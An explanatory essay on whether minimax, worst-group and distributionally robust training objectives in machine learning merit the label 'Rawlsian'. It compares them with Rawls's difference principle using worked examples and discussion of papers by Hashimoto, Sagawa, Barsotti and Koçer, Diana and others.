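# Calling minimax and distributionally robust training objectives Rawlsian

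## Rawls's theory and the worst-group objective

In machine learning, "Rawlsian" describes training objectives that rate a model by its performance on the group it serves worst. The label comes from John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher. One part of his theory of justice, the difference principle, allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues presented a form of robust training as an instance of that theory. Many papers have used the label since, and critics have objected to it.

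The objectives are one-line formulas, while Rawls's theory is about how a whole society should arrange its institutions. A fairly exact description of each makes it easier to see what the objectives take from the theory.

### The training objectives

A model here is a program with adjustable parameters that turns an input (a loan application, a photograph, a sentence) into a prediction. Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions good, and it requires a loss, which is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The notation $\ell(\theta; z)$ means the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$ on a data point $z$, where $z$ includes both the input and the correct answer.

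The standard procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means training a model to have the lowest average loss over the data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Every data point has the same weight here, so a group's pull on the result grows with its size. To see this, divide the data into groups and let $P_k$ be the distribution of data in group $k$. The group risk is the model's expected loss on the members of that one group:

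$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_k}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population, the average loss is $\sum_k p_k R_k(\theta)$. A group with a one percent share can do terribly without moving the average much.

The worst-group objective (also called the minimax or min-max objective) drops the shares altogether:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{k} \; R_k(\theta)$$

The worst-group objective measures each candidate model by its largest risk on any group. The solution is the model for which this largest risk is smallest. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) calls such a model min-max fair.

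Suppose 90 percent of a service's users belong to group A and 10 percent to group B, and the developer can choose among three models.

| Model | Loss for group A | Loss for group B | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer who uses ERM chooses Model 1. Its loss for B is eight times its loss for A, but B has so few members that they add only 0.04 to the average. A developer who uses the worst-group objective chooses Model 2, which halves B's loss, doubles A's, and raises the average from 0.085 to 0.11. A developer who requires strictly equal losses can choose only Model 3.

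(The worst-group objective depends on the largest risk and nothing else, so it leaves some ties open. A fourth model with a loss of 0.20 for both groups would score exactly as well as Model 2, even though group A would be worse off under it.)

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is the more general idea. Developers rarely know exactly what mix of cases a model will meet after release. In DRO they therefore specify a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions around the data, the uncertainty set, and train the model to have the lowest loss on the worst distribution in it:

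$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

(The supremum, "sup", is the maximum, or the tightest upper bound where no maximum exists.)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explains that the worst-group objective is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) in which the uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture with weights $q_k$ is $\sum_k q_k R_k(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group risks. This average cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight is on the worst-served group. Minimizing the worst-case loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimizing the largest group risk. Sagawa and colleagues call this version group DRO.

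A smaller uncertainty set can change which model DRO selects. Suppose the developer in the example wants protection only against mixtures in which B makes up at most 15 percent of users. The worst case is then 0.1025 for Model 1 and 0.115 for Model 2, so Model 1 wins, as it does under ERM. The models tie when the limit is 20 percent, and Model 2 wins only when the limit is higher. DRO therefore covers a range of objectives. At one end is ERM, whose set contains only the training distribution, and the worst-group objective is far toward the other end.

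To address the complaint that min-max training can focus on one group for which every available model does badly, Abernethy and colleagues propose a similar adjustable parameter, which controls how much each group's data is blended with data from the whole population. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very large uncertainty sets, such as those containing every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data, can produce overly pessimistic models that are trained to handle distributions that will never occur in practice.

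How much the choice of objective matters in practice depends on whether there is a trade-off between groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with four groups (each hair color, for men and for women). The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The ERM model correctly classified 94.8 percent of new photographs overall and 41.1 percent in its worst group. Group DRO at first had the same worst-group accuracy. Both models classified nearly every training photograph correctly, and a model with zero training loss is optimal under either objective.

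ERM and group DRO gave different results once a strong penalty kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group was then 37.8 percent for ERM and 86.7 percent for group DRO, while average accuracy was 95.8 and 93.5 percent. These figures are from 2019, and newer models would have different ones, but in general average and worst-group training conflict only where no model can bring every group's loss to zero.

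### Justice as fairness

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) set out a theory he called justice as fairness. Its subject is the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions taken as one system. His examples include the political constitution, the legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. These institutions fix people's rights and duties and shape how well they can hope to do in life. As a rough test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts an institution as part of the basic structure if no lasting society can do without some form of it. Political mechanisms, rules of property and the family meet this test, but religion, though influential, does not, because societies can and do exist without its support.

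Rawls proposed two principles for this structure and kept adjusting their wording for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* uses the version from his late book *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). The first principle gives each person "the same indefeasible claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", provided that everyone else can have the same scheme. These liberties are freedom of conscience, speech and association, the right to vote, and the protection of the rule of law.

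The second principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions:

- They must go with "offices and positions open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity".
- They must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". This condition is the difference principle.

Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, treats the very similar text in Rawls's *Political Liberalism* as the final form. The main addition is a guarantee of the "fair value" of the political liberties, and only those, so that equally able and motivated citizens have similar chances of influencing politics, whether rich or poor.

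Fair equality of opportunity requires, beyond an absence of discrimination, that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of office and position, whatever their social origin. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, summarize this for machine-learning readers with the slogan "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, if talent and willingness are spread evenly across social classes, about a quarter of the people in any occupation should come from each quarter of the income distribution.

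Rawls's first principle takes precedence over his second, and within the second, fair equality of opportunity takes precedence over the difference principle (Buijsman, 2023, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*). This ordering is called lexical priority, which means that a later principle applies only once the earlier ones are satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with military conscription. A government might want to exempt college students from a draft because educated civilians make the economy more productive. Rawls's first principle forbids this. The draft severely restricts basic liberty, so it must fall equally on everyone able to serve, even if the economy grows more slowly as a result.

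To apply the difference principle, one has to know who the least advantaged are, and for that one needs a measure of advantage. Rawls's measure is a list of primary goods:

- the basic rights and liberties;
- freedom of movement and a free choice among a wide range of occupations;
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the recognition by institutions that gives citizens a sense of their own worth.

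Rawls's account of why primary goods matter changed. According to *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, *A Theory of Justice* presents them as general means that all rational people presumably want, whatever their ends. The *Restatement* ties them more closely to citizenship, because people need them to develop and exercise the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming and pursuing an idea of a good life. The least advantaged are the social group with the lowest expectation of primary goods over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible examples, unskilled laborers and people with less than half the median wealth and income over their lifetimes.

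Rawls argues for these principles over others using a thought experiment called the original position. In it, parties behind a "veil of ignorance" must agree, once and for all, on principles for the basic structure of the society they will live in. None of them knows his class, social status, natural talents, idea of a good life or even his own attitude to risk. They also do not know how rich or developed their society is. They do know in general how economies and human psychology work, and that goods are moderately scarce. Each wants as large a share of primary goods as possible and is moved by neither envy nor benevolence towards the others.

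Nobody in this situation can tailor the principles to suit his own position, so Rawls argues that what the parties agree to will be fair. He also argues that they would choose his two principles over utilitarian ones, such as the principle that society should maximize average utility.

### The resemblance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference principle with an example similar to the three models. It compares four imaginary economies by the average lifetime income that a representative member of each of three groups would receive.

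| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

The difference principle selects Economy C, which corresponds to Model 2, because the least advantaged get 30,000 there and at most 20,000 in any other economy. If the three groups are equally large, Economy D has by far the highest average income, so it corresponds to Model 1, the choice under ERM. Economy A has perfect equality and corresponds to Model 3. Maximizing the smallest income and minimizing the largest loss are the same operation with the sign reversed, and both rank options by the position of the worst off.

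Rawls's theory and the worst-group objective are also alternatives to similar approaches. Rawls developed his theory chiefly as an alternative to utilitarianism, which in its average form takes the mean of everyone's utility, just as ERM takes the mean of the losses.

Rawls's principle and the worst-group objective also both allow inequality when it benefits the worst-off group. Rawls thinks it unjust that "some should have less in order that others may prosper", but he sees no injustice in larger gains for a few if those gains improve the situation of the less fortunate. His principle permits Economy C, where the richest group has five times the income of the poorest, because everyone is better off than under the equal incomes of Economy A. Similarly, the worst-group objective ranks Model 2 above Model 3 because both groups have lower loss under Model 2, even though group B's loss is twice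 group A's.

Abernethy and colleagues make this a selling point. Many older fairness methods aim to equalize a model's performance across groups, and a developer can sometimes reach that goal only by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. Legal scholars and ethicists call this "leveling down" and have criticized it at length. Min-max training, on their account, worsens performance for one group only when doing so helps the group that is worst off. (That is true of Model 2 against Model 1. It needs some sensible way of breaking ties to be true in every case.)

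Rawls's theory and the worst-group objective also become relevant under similar conditions, though this likeness is less obvious. Rawls holds that questions of justice arise only under moderate scarcity, where people make conflicting claims on goods that cannot satisfy them all. There was no comparable conflict for the hair-color classifiers that fitted their training data perfectly, because a perfect fit minimizes both the average and the worst-group training loss.

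Readers of Rawls disagree about the difference principle, and how exactly the worst-group objective matches it depends partly on which reading one accepts. The legal scholars David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana read it as an instruction to raise the absolute position of the least advantaged as much as possible, which is exactly the form of the worst-group objective. Freeman reads it as a principle of reciprocity between the better and the worse off. On his reading, citizens may decide democratically how much inequality to accept, but their institutions must then benefit the least advantaged as much as possible at that level of inequality. He grants that some of Rawls's own explanations seem to describe maximizing the absolute position. Both readings exclude Economy D, in which the richest group is better off than in Economy C but the poorest is worse off.

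These similarities help explain why the name caught on. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) introduces the min-max formula as "the Rawlsian criterion" and then goes on to the algorithm. But a formula can resemble a principle without having the same justification. Rawls defended the difference principle as the last in an ordered list of principles for the institutions that shape people's whole lives, and he argued that people would agree to it without knowing their own place in society. Does any of that defense give the developer in the example a reason to choose Model 2?

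## The claim that robust training is an instance of Rawls's theory

Rawls's argument about stability over time looks like the part of his defense most useful to a developer. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) base much of their case on it in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They describe their work as "a direct instantiation of John Rawls' theory on distributive justice and stability", with predictive accuracy as the resource a developer allocates. They define the difference principle as maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. Citing Rawls's *Restatement*, they add that the principle is stable as well as fair, because minorities under it consent to the status quo and try to maintain it.

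The claim involves more than a likeness between two formulas, because an online service has a stability problem similar to the one in Rawls's theory. People whom a speech recognizer keeps misunderstanding can stop using it. The developer then no longer gets their recordings to train on, and the next model may serve people like them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues call the starting condition, high average accuracy but low accuracy for a minority, representation disparity. They call its growth over successive rounds of training disparity amplification. If a developer protects accuracy for the worst-served group, its members have a reason to stay, and the arrangement can last.

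Elsewhere in the paper they word the claim more cautiously, though the mathematics is the same under either wording. In the abstract they claim only to work "in the spirit of Rawlsian distributive justice", and in the closing discussion they write that their arguments "mirror Rawls' arguments against utilitarianism".

### How average training can lose a minority

Training happens in rounds, and each user belongs to one of several groups. The developer does not know who belongs to which group, how large the groups are, or even how many there are. Between rounds, each group keeps a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of its users and gains $b_k$ new ones. The expected number of users in group $k$, written $\lambda_k$, therefore changes like this:

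$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

The retention function $\nu$ falls as a group's risk rises. In the simplest version, $\nu(x) = 1 - x$, a group with a risk of 0.20 loses a fifth of its users each round.

Models 1 to 3 from the earlier example show the problem. Suppose B starts at 25 percent of users, and 750 people from group A and 250 from group B join the service every round. A developer who uses ERM chooses Model 2 at first, because its average loss is 0.125 and Model 1's is 0.1375. A developer who uses the worst-group objective also chooses Model 2. But under Model 2 the service loses 20 percent of its B users each round and only 10 percent of its A users. B's share falls to 24 percent after one round and below 20 percent after seven. Model 1 then has the lower average loss, so the ERM developer switches to it, B's loss doubles to 0.40, and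 B's share falls towards 4 percent. The worst-group developer keeps Model 2, and B's share levels off at about 14 percent.

(The ERM developer also ends up with more users in total, about 15,600 against 8,750. So the dynamics alone do not make the worst-group objective the better commercial choice.)

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under ERM, a fair state with equal group sizes and equal losses does not survive a small disturbance if lowering one group's loss raises the others' by enough and users react strongly enough to losses. In their simplest example, the members of one group are all at −1 and those of the other at 1, and the model is a single number whose loss is its squared distance from the user. The number 0 gives both groups the same loss. With the retention function $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$, their measure of how strongly ERM reacts to an imbalance is 4, above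 the stability limit of about 3.4, so any small imbalance pushes the model away from 0 and eventually to one of the two groups. If the loss is the unsquared distance, no retention function can make 0 stable, because the number that minimizes average loss jumps to the larger group as soon as the group sizes differ.

### A bound for groups that nobody has identified

A developer who knew the groups could minimize the largest group risk directly. Developers of speech recognizers or translation systems usually lack that information, so Hashimoto and colleagues use DRO with an uncertainty set that is large enough to contain every group above a certain size, whoever its members are. They measure the distance between distributions with the chi-square divergence:

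$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2 dP$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the number of times more common a case is under $Q$ than under the population distribution $P$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The uncertainty set is a "ball" around $P$, which contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most some radius $r$. Let $R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r)$ be the model's highest expected loss on any distribution in that ball. The central theorem is that, for a group with population share $p_k$,

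$$R_k(\theta) \le R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r_k), \qquad r_k = \left(\frac{1}{p_k} - 1\right)^2$$

The proof is short. Since group $k$ is a share $p_k$ of the population, no case can be more than $1/p_k$ times as common in the group as in the population. This limits the group's divergence from the population to at most $r_k$, so the group's own distribution is somewhere in the ball. The worst distribution in the ball must then be at least as bad as the group's. (Strictly, this step needs a group of no more than half the population. The smallest group always qualifies, and its radius covers the larger groups too.)

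So the developer needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group worth protecting. If the limit is 20 percent, the radius is $(5-1)^2 = 16$, and if it is 10 percent, the radius is $(10-1)^2 = 81$. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the same radius for models that predict the time until an event such as death.

The theorem gives an upper bound, so a low value of $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ means that every group of the chosen size has low expected loss. A high value is harder to interpret, because the ball contains much more than the groups. A 20 percent group that shares no cases with the rest of the population has a divergence of 4, but the radius is 16. A ball of that radius includes any subset of users down to one seventeenth of the population, about 6 percent, and a ball of radius 81 includes subsets down to about 1.2 percent. The users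 in such a subset may have nothing in common except high losses.

This can lead DRO to protect the wrong people. Suppose again that B is 10 percent of users. Under Model 2, A's average loss is 0.10 and B's is 0.20. A's average could be 0.10 because everyone in A has that loss, or because one ninth of A has a loss of 0.90 and the rest have none. In the second case, the members of A with high losses are 10 percent of all users, and DRO will concentrate on them even though A is the better-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as the worst case for their approach. They expect the bound to be tight in the opposite case, where all members of a group have the same loss.

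A similar problem arises with classification error, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The worst distribution may then consist entirely of mistakes. At a radius of 16, this happens to every classifier that is wrong on more than about 6 percent of cases. These classifiers all get the highest possible robust loss, so the bound cannot distinguish good ones from bad ones. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) reports that for common classification losses and uncertainty sets this flexible, robust training behaves much like ERM.

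*DORO* (2021) and *Contextures* (2025) analyze a tighter bound, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst-served fraction of cases. If that fraction equals the smallest group's share, CVaR is at least as high as the largest group risk and no higher than the chi-square bound. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimize and did better in their trials than other divergences in the same family.

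Searching through all the distributions in a ball sounds laborious, but an equivalent formula, the dual form, avoids the search:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \inf_{\eta}\; C \left(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\big(\ell(\theta; z) - \eta\big)_+^2\Big]\right)^{1/2} + \eta$$

Here $C$ is a constant that grows with the radius, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Losses below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing, and the others contribute the square of the amount by which they exceed it. With a threshold of 0.3, a loss of 0.4 contributes 0.01 and a loss of 0.5 contributes 0.04. A developer can train an ordinary neural network this way and choose the threshold by trial and error, since every threshold gives a valid upper bound.

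Choosing how many of the highest-loss cases to train on is difficult. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* objects that the selected cases must make up a portion of the data close in size to the smallest group, so the developer has to try a wider range of settings. It also objects that training on only the highest-loss cases can hurt overall accuracy.

The paper's last theoretical result extends the bound over time and comes closest to Rawls's idea of stability. If every group starts above a minimum share, supplies more than that share of new users, and has a low enough risk in each round, then no group falls below the minimum. In the example with 750 and 250 new users, suppose the developer wants B's share to stay above 10 percent. Under Model 2, the service needs to keep 75 percent of its B users each round, and it keeps 80 percent. Under Model 1, the requirement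 rises to 87.5 percent because A's users leave more slowly, and the service keeps only 60 percent of B. A developer who cannot see B's loss has to check the condition with the robust loss, which is higher. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is "hard to verify in practice" and turn to experiments.

### The simulation and the autocomplete study

The simulation has two groups of data points, drawn from two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds in a plane. One straight line classifies both groups accurately, but the line that best classifies either group alone is right only half the time on the other. Each group gains 1,000 users per round and loses users in proportion to the classifier's errors on that group. The groups start equal in size, so which one becomes the minority depends on chance.

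With ERM, the smaller group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most of the ten runs. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. Even when the minority was 1 percent of the data, its accuracy under DRO was 75 percent. The threshold in these runs was 0.95, the best value for a smallest group of 20 percent. A data point's loss exceeds this threshold only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability below about 39 percent, so at any moment the classifier was learning only from points it got wrong.

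In the simulation, users behave as the theory assumes, and the method does what the theory predicts. To get evidence about people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems for tweets. They used tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by the estimated demographic group of the writer, and they call the two groups' dialects African-American English and Standard-American English. The training data contained 366,361 tweets. Hashimoto and colleagues trained one model with ERM and one with DRO on each of five mixtures, in which African-American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent of the tweets. All ten were bigram models, which predict the next word from the previous word alone.

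They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, using a mouse and an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the ten systems, and then filled in a survey. They collected 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in all.

| Minority outcome | ERM | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.0 |
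| Retention | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for Standard-American English, while the worse-served group made a sizable gain. Defenders of the name "Rawlsian" would hope for this result.

The study is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, however. Hashimoto and colleagues assigned each worker a dialect and did not recruit speakers of it, so a "minority user" here is anyone who happened to retype tweets in African-American English. The retention figure comes from a yes-or-no question about whether the worker would use the suggestions for "your own writing task", and that writing could be in any dialect. The satisfaction figure comes from the question "how happy were you with this hit", where a hit is Mechanical Turk's word for a task. (The survey also asked about satisfaction with the suggestions themselves, but that question served as a quality check.)

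Hashimoto and colleagues simulated users staying with or leaving the service because a real online experiment would have cost too much. They based the simulation on retention and satisfaction, which they estimated from the survey answers for every possible mixture. The comparison with Rawls's stability depends on a minority staying with a service that treats it well, but the study shows only that people who typed text in the minority dialect preferred the DRO system.

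Hashimoto and colleagues found it counterintuitive that the minority group had higher satisfaction and retention. The workers' comments suggested that they valued correct completion of slang more than completion of common words. The benefit people got from the system therefore did not quite follow the loss it was trained on, so a developer who treats accuracy as the resource to distribute may end up with a rather different distribution of satisfaction.

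### Reservations in the same paper

Hashimoto and colleagues write that the critiques of Rawlsian justice also apply to their arguments, and they list three: that it concerns an abstract worst-off group rather than demographic groups or individuals, that it is extremely risk-averse, and that utilitarianism with diminishing returns is a good alternative. They take no position on whether Rawls was right and leave "finding a suitable philosophical framework for loss minimization" to later work.

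Even if robust training is an instance of Rawls's theory, that is a reason to use it only for someone who already accepts the theory. For someone who prefers average utility, the only new reason is the argument about users who leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues also call the method unsuitable for "high-stakes fairness applications such as classifiers for loans, criminality, or admissions". The bound is loose, so the people DRO protects may differ from the demographic groups known to have suffered from historical and social bias. Outliers are also a problem. Statisticians usually want to discard corrupted data points, but DRO gives them more weight because their losses are high. An adversary could plant bad data that looks just like data from a badly served minority. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both robust to such data and fair to unknown groups.

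### A derivation from the veil of ignorance

Later papers often repeated the Rawlsian name without adding to the argument for it. Barsotti and Koçer (2022) make this complaint in *MinMax fairness*. They say that some researchers, including Hashimoto and colleagues, saw the connection to Rawls but never worked out how their solutions follow from his principles, and so never explained why those solutions are fair.

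In their view, machine learning has reached the impasse that political philosophy was in around the middle of the twentieth century. There are many definitions of fairness, people can object to each of them with good arguments, and nobody has a compelling reason to choose one. Rawls responded to the earlier impasse by asking what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, and Barsotti and Koçer want to use the same argument for algorithms. Their reasoning, which they give in prose, has roughly five steps:

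1. People start life in different circumstances, for reasons such as ethnicity, gender and natural talent that they did not choose. Inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the people whom these factors disadvantage. The premise is moral and comes from Rawls. Their example is high pay for surgeons, which is fair if everyone has access to health care and patients get better treatment as a result.
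2. Rational people who did not know their own condition would choose the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The premise is that everyone behind the veil faces the same possibility of being disadvantaged and wants to guard against it.
3. For a predictive model, maximizing the smallest utility means minimizing the largest error. The premise is that a model's utility to a person falls as its error on that person grows.
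4. A developer can find disadvantaged people by looking at a model's systematic errors, without any demographic data. The premise is empirical: people who suffer such errors are most likely to have sensitive characteristics that put them at a disadvantage.
5. A model is therefore fair if no subgroup in the data suffers more systematic errors than the others. Barsotti and Koçer call this MinMax fairness.

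Barsotti and Koçer claim that this definition has several advantages over methods that aim for parity between groups. They argue that it rests on a general argument, so the developer does not have to make an arbitrary choice. It also covers unrecorded disadvantages, including those of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and it does not improve equality merely by making the model worse for those it serves well.

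The derivation goes further than Hashimoto and colleagues did because it specifies which of Rawls's arguments is supposed to support the objective. But some of its steps need more than their stated premises. An equal possibility of being disadvantaged does not lead to maximin without a further reason to make the worst outcome decisive. Someone with a 90 percent chance of being in group A and a 10 percent chance of being in group B has an expected loss of 0.085 under Model 1 and 0.11 under Model 2, so based on expected loss alone they should choose Model 1, as ERM does.

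The argument moves from Rawls's theory to models almost entirely in the third step, which Barsotti and Koçer defend only briefly. Rawls's parties choose principles for a whole society, and the third step replaces their prospects in life with the size of an error. Barsotti and Koçer also compare the missing demographic data in the fourth step to the veil of ignorance, but the two are not much alike, because the veil stops people from choosing principles that favor themselves and an algorithm without demographic data isn't choosing principles.

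A more basic problem with the conclusion is that the definition does not match the objective. Read literally, the definition makes MinMax fairness a parity requirement. Model 2, the worst-group choice, counts as unfair because its losses are unequal, while Model 3 counts as fair even though both groups do worse under it. The definition therefore permits the leveling down for which Barsotti and Koçer criticize parity.

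Barsotti and Koçer's worked example is about credit, one of the uses for which Hashimoto and colleagues called their own method unsuitable. Ten imaginary applicants have received loans, and a simple linear model estimates each applicant's probability of default from whether they ever had an education loan, have a permanent contract, have traveled abroad, and live in a suburb. An estimate of 0.4 or more counts as a prediction of default. Applicants 7 to 10 live in a suburb and defaulted. Applicant 6 also lives in a suburb but repaid, and the only difference in the model's inputs is that applicant 6 has had an education loan. The model gives applicant 6 a default probability of 0.475, which is its largest error and its only wrong classification. Barsotti and Koçer then double applicant 6's weight and train the model again.

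| Applicants | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.475 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.267 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.119 | 0.156 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.143 | 0.156 |

Applicant 6 now gets the correct classification, and so does everyone else. Barsotti and Koçer conclude that the method helped the vulnerable person without creating new vulnerabilities and made the model more accurate. That is true of the yes-or-no predictions, but they measure utility by the size of the error, and by that measure seven of the ten people are worse off and the average error is higher. This is the usual trade-off in worst-case training, and someone who accepts the difference principle can defend it. But Barsotti and Koçer deny that there is a trade-off when they write in their summary that the gains do not reduce other groups' utility.

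The new model is not the minimax solution either, because a rule that predicts default for people who live in a suburb and never had an education loan fits all ten cases perfectly. The linear model can express this rule with a coefficient of 1 for the suburb, −1 for the education loan and 0 for the other two facts, if negative estimates count as zero, as they do in the example. Since the same rule minimizes both the average error and the worst error, these ten borrowers present no conflict between the average and the worst off for a principle of justice to settle.

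## "Rawlsian" as an inherited name for maximin

Barsotti and Koçer tried to derive the worst-group objective from Rawls because they thought earlier papers had skipped that step. One possible answer is that those papers had nothing to derive, because "Rawlsian" is a technical name for a formula, much as "utilitarian" can name a sum. On this view, a researcher who uses the term makes no claim about Rawls's theory.

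One rough test of whether a paper uses "Rawlsian" only as a name for maximin is to replace the word with "maximin" throughout and see whether the argument loses a premise. Many papers lose none, but a few lose their main reason for the objective.

### The economists' usage

Economists used "Rawlsian" as the name of a formula decades before machine-learning researchers did. In welfare economics, a social welfare function takes the utility of everyone in a society, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and returns one number by which to rank that society against others. The utilitarian function is the sum of the utilities, and the Rawlsian function is the lowest of them:

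$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \sum_i u_i \qquad\qquad W_{\text{Rawlsian}} = \min_i u_i$$

Amartya Sen discussed the maximin rule in connection with Rawls in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Peter Hammond named the difference principle in the title of a 1976 article, *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle*.

This function already departs from the difference principle, because it compares people by utility and Rawls compares them by primary goods. Suppose two people have the same rights, opportunities and income, but one of them is in constant pain and has a much lower utility. Rawls's measure treats them as equally well placed, whereas the economists' function gives priority to the person in pain, which may well be the better view. The function also leaves out lexical priority, since it ranks two societies as equal whenever their lowest utilities are equal,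 even if only one of them protects freedom of speech.

Machine-learning researchers then changed the inputs again:

| Rule | Measure of a person's position | Whose position decides |
|---|---|---|
| Difference principle | Primary goods over a whole life | The least advantaged social group |
| Rawlsian social welfare function | Utility | The person with the lowest utility |
| Worst-group objective | Loss under one model | The group with the highest average loss |

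Welfare economists also have arguments for the minimum that do not rely on Rawls. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a derivation that starts from the axioms for a family of weighted averages in which worse-off people have larger weights. It then adds the requirement that a small enough transfer of utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one is always an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer, and only the minimum meets this requirement.

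The requirement is strong. In the earlier example, Model 2 has a loss of 0.10 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The worst-group objective would replace it with a model with losses of 0.19 and 0.199, which nearly doubles A's loss to lower B's by 0.001. Someone who likes Model 2 because it helps B a lot and harms A only modestly may not like the axiom.

The maximin principle is also older than Rawls's theory. Cousins traces it to work that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1939 and 1945, and describes Rawls as applying it to the original position. A statistician who trains a model for the worst case may therefore be following Wald rather than Rawls. Rawls also asked readers to distinguish the difference principle from the maximin rule.

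### The formula without Rawls

Several well-known papers on minimax fairness argue for it without appealing to Rawls. In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues want "to make sure that the worst-off group is as well-off as possible", which sounds a lot like the difference principle. But they argue for this goal by comparing minimax with methods that equalize error across groups. A minimax model has the lowest achievable maximum group error, so no group has a higher error under it than under a model that gives every group the same error, and some may do better.

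Diana and colleagues show the size of the effect on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. Their minimax model had group errors between about 0.295 and 0.325. The equal-error model was worse for every group, with errors of 0.38 to 0.39. A utilitarian would choose the minimax model over the equal-error one here as readily as a Rawlsian would.

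Diana and colleagues also run the method on groups that nobody could treat unjustly. In data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, the groups are the four seasons. Equalizing the errors raised the error for winter and autumn without reducing it for spring and summer. In data on network connections, the groups are communication protocols. They remark that some of these data sets have no obvious fairness considerations, but that minimax training still makes sense wherever a developer wants to protect the worst-performing context.

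In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) minimize worst-group risk only among Pareto-efficient classifiers, meaning those for which no alternative is at least as good for every group and better for one. This added condition breaks ties like the earlier one, where it selects Model 2 over a model with a loss of 0.20 for both groups.

They justify the rule by the principle of "no unnecessary harm", which they think especially fitting in fields such as healthcare, where the quality of the service matters most. In one experiment they predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. They included the outcome among the sensitive attributes because ordinary training performed poorly on patients who died. Ordinary training gave 89.5 percent accuracy on average and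 19.0 percent in the worst group, while their method gave 76.2 percent on average and 72.6 percent in the worst group. In another experiment, on photographs of skin lesions, the groups were the seven possible diagnoses.

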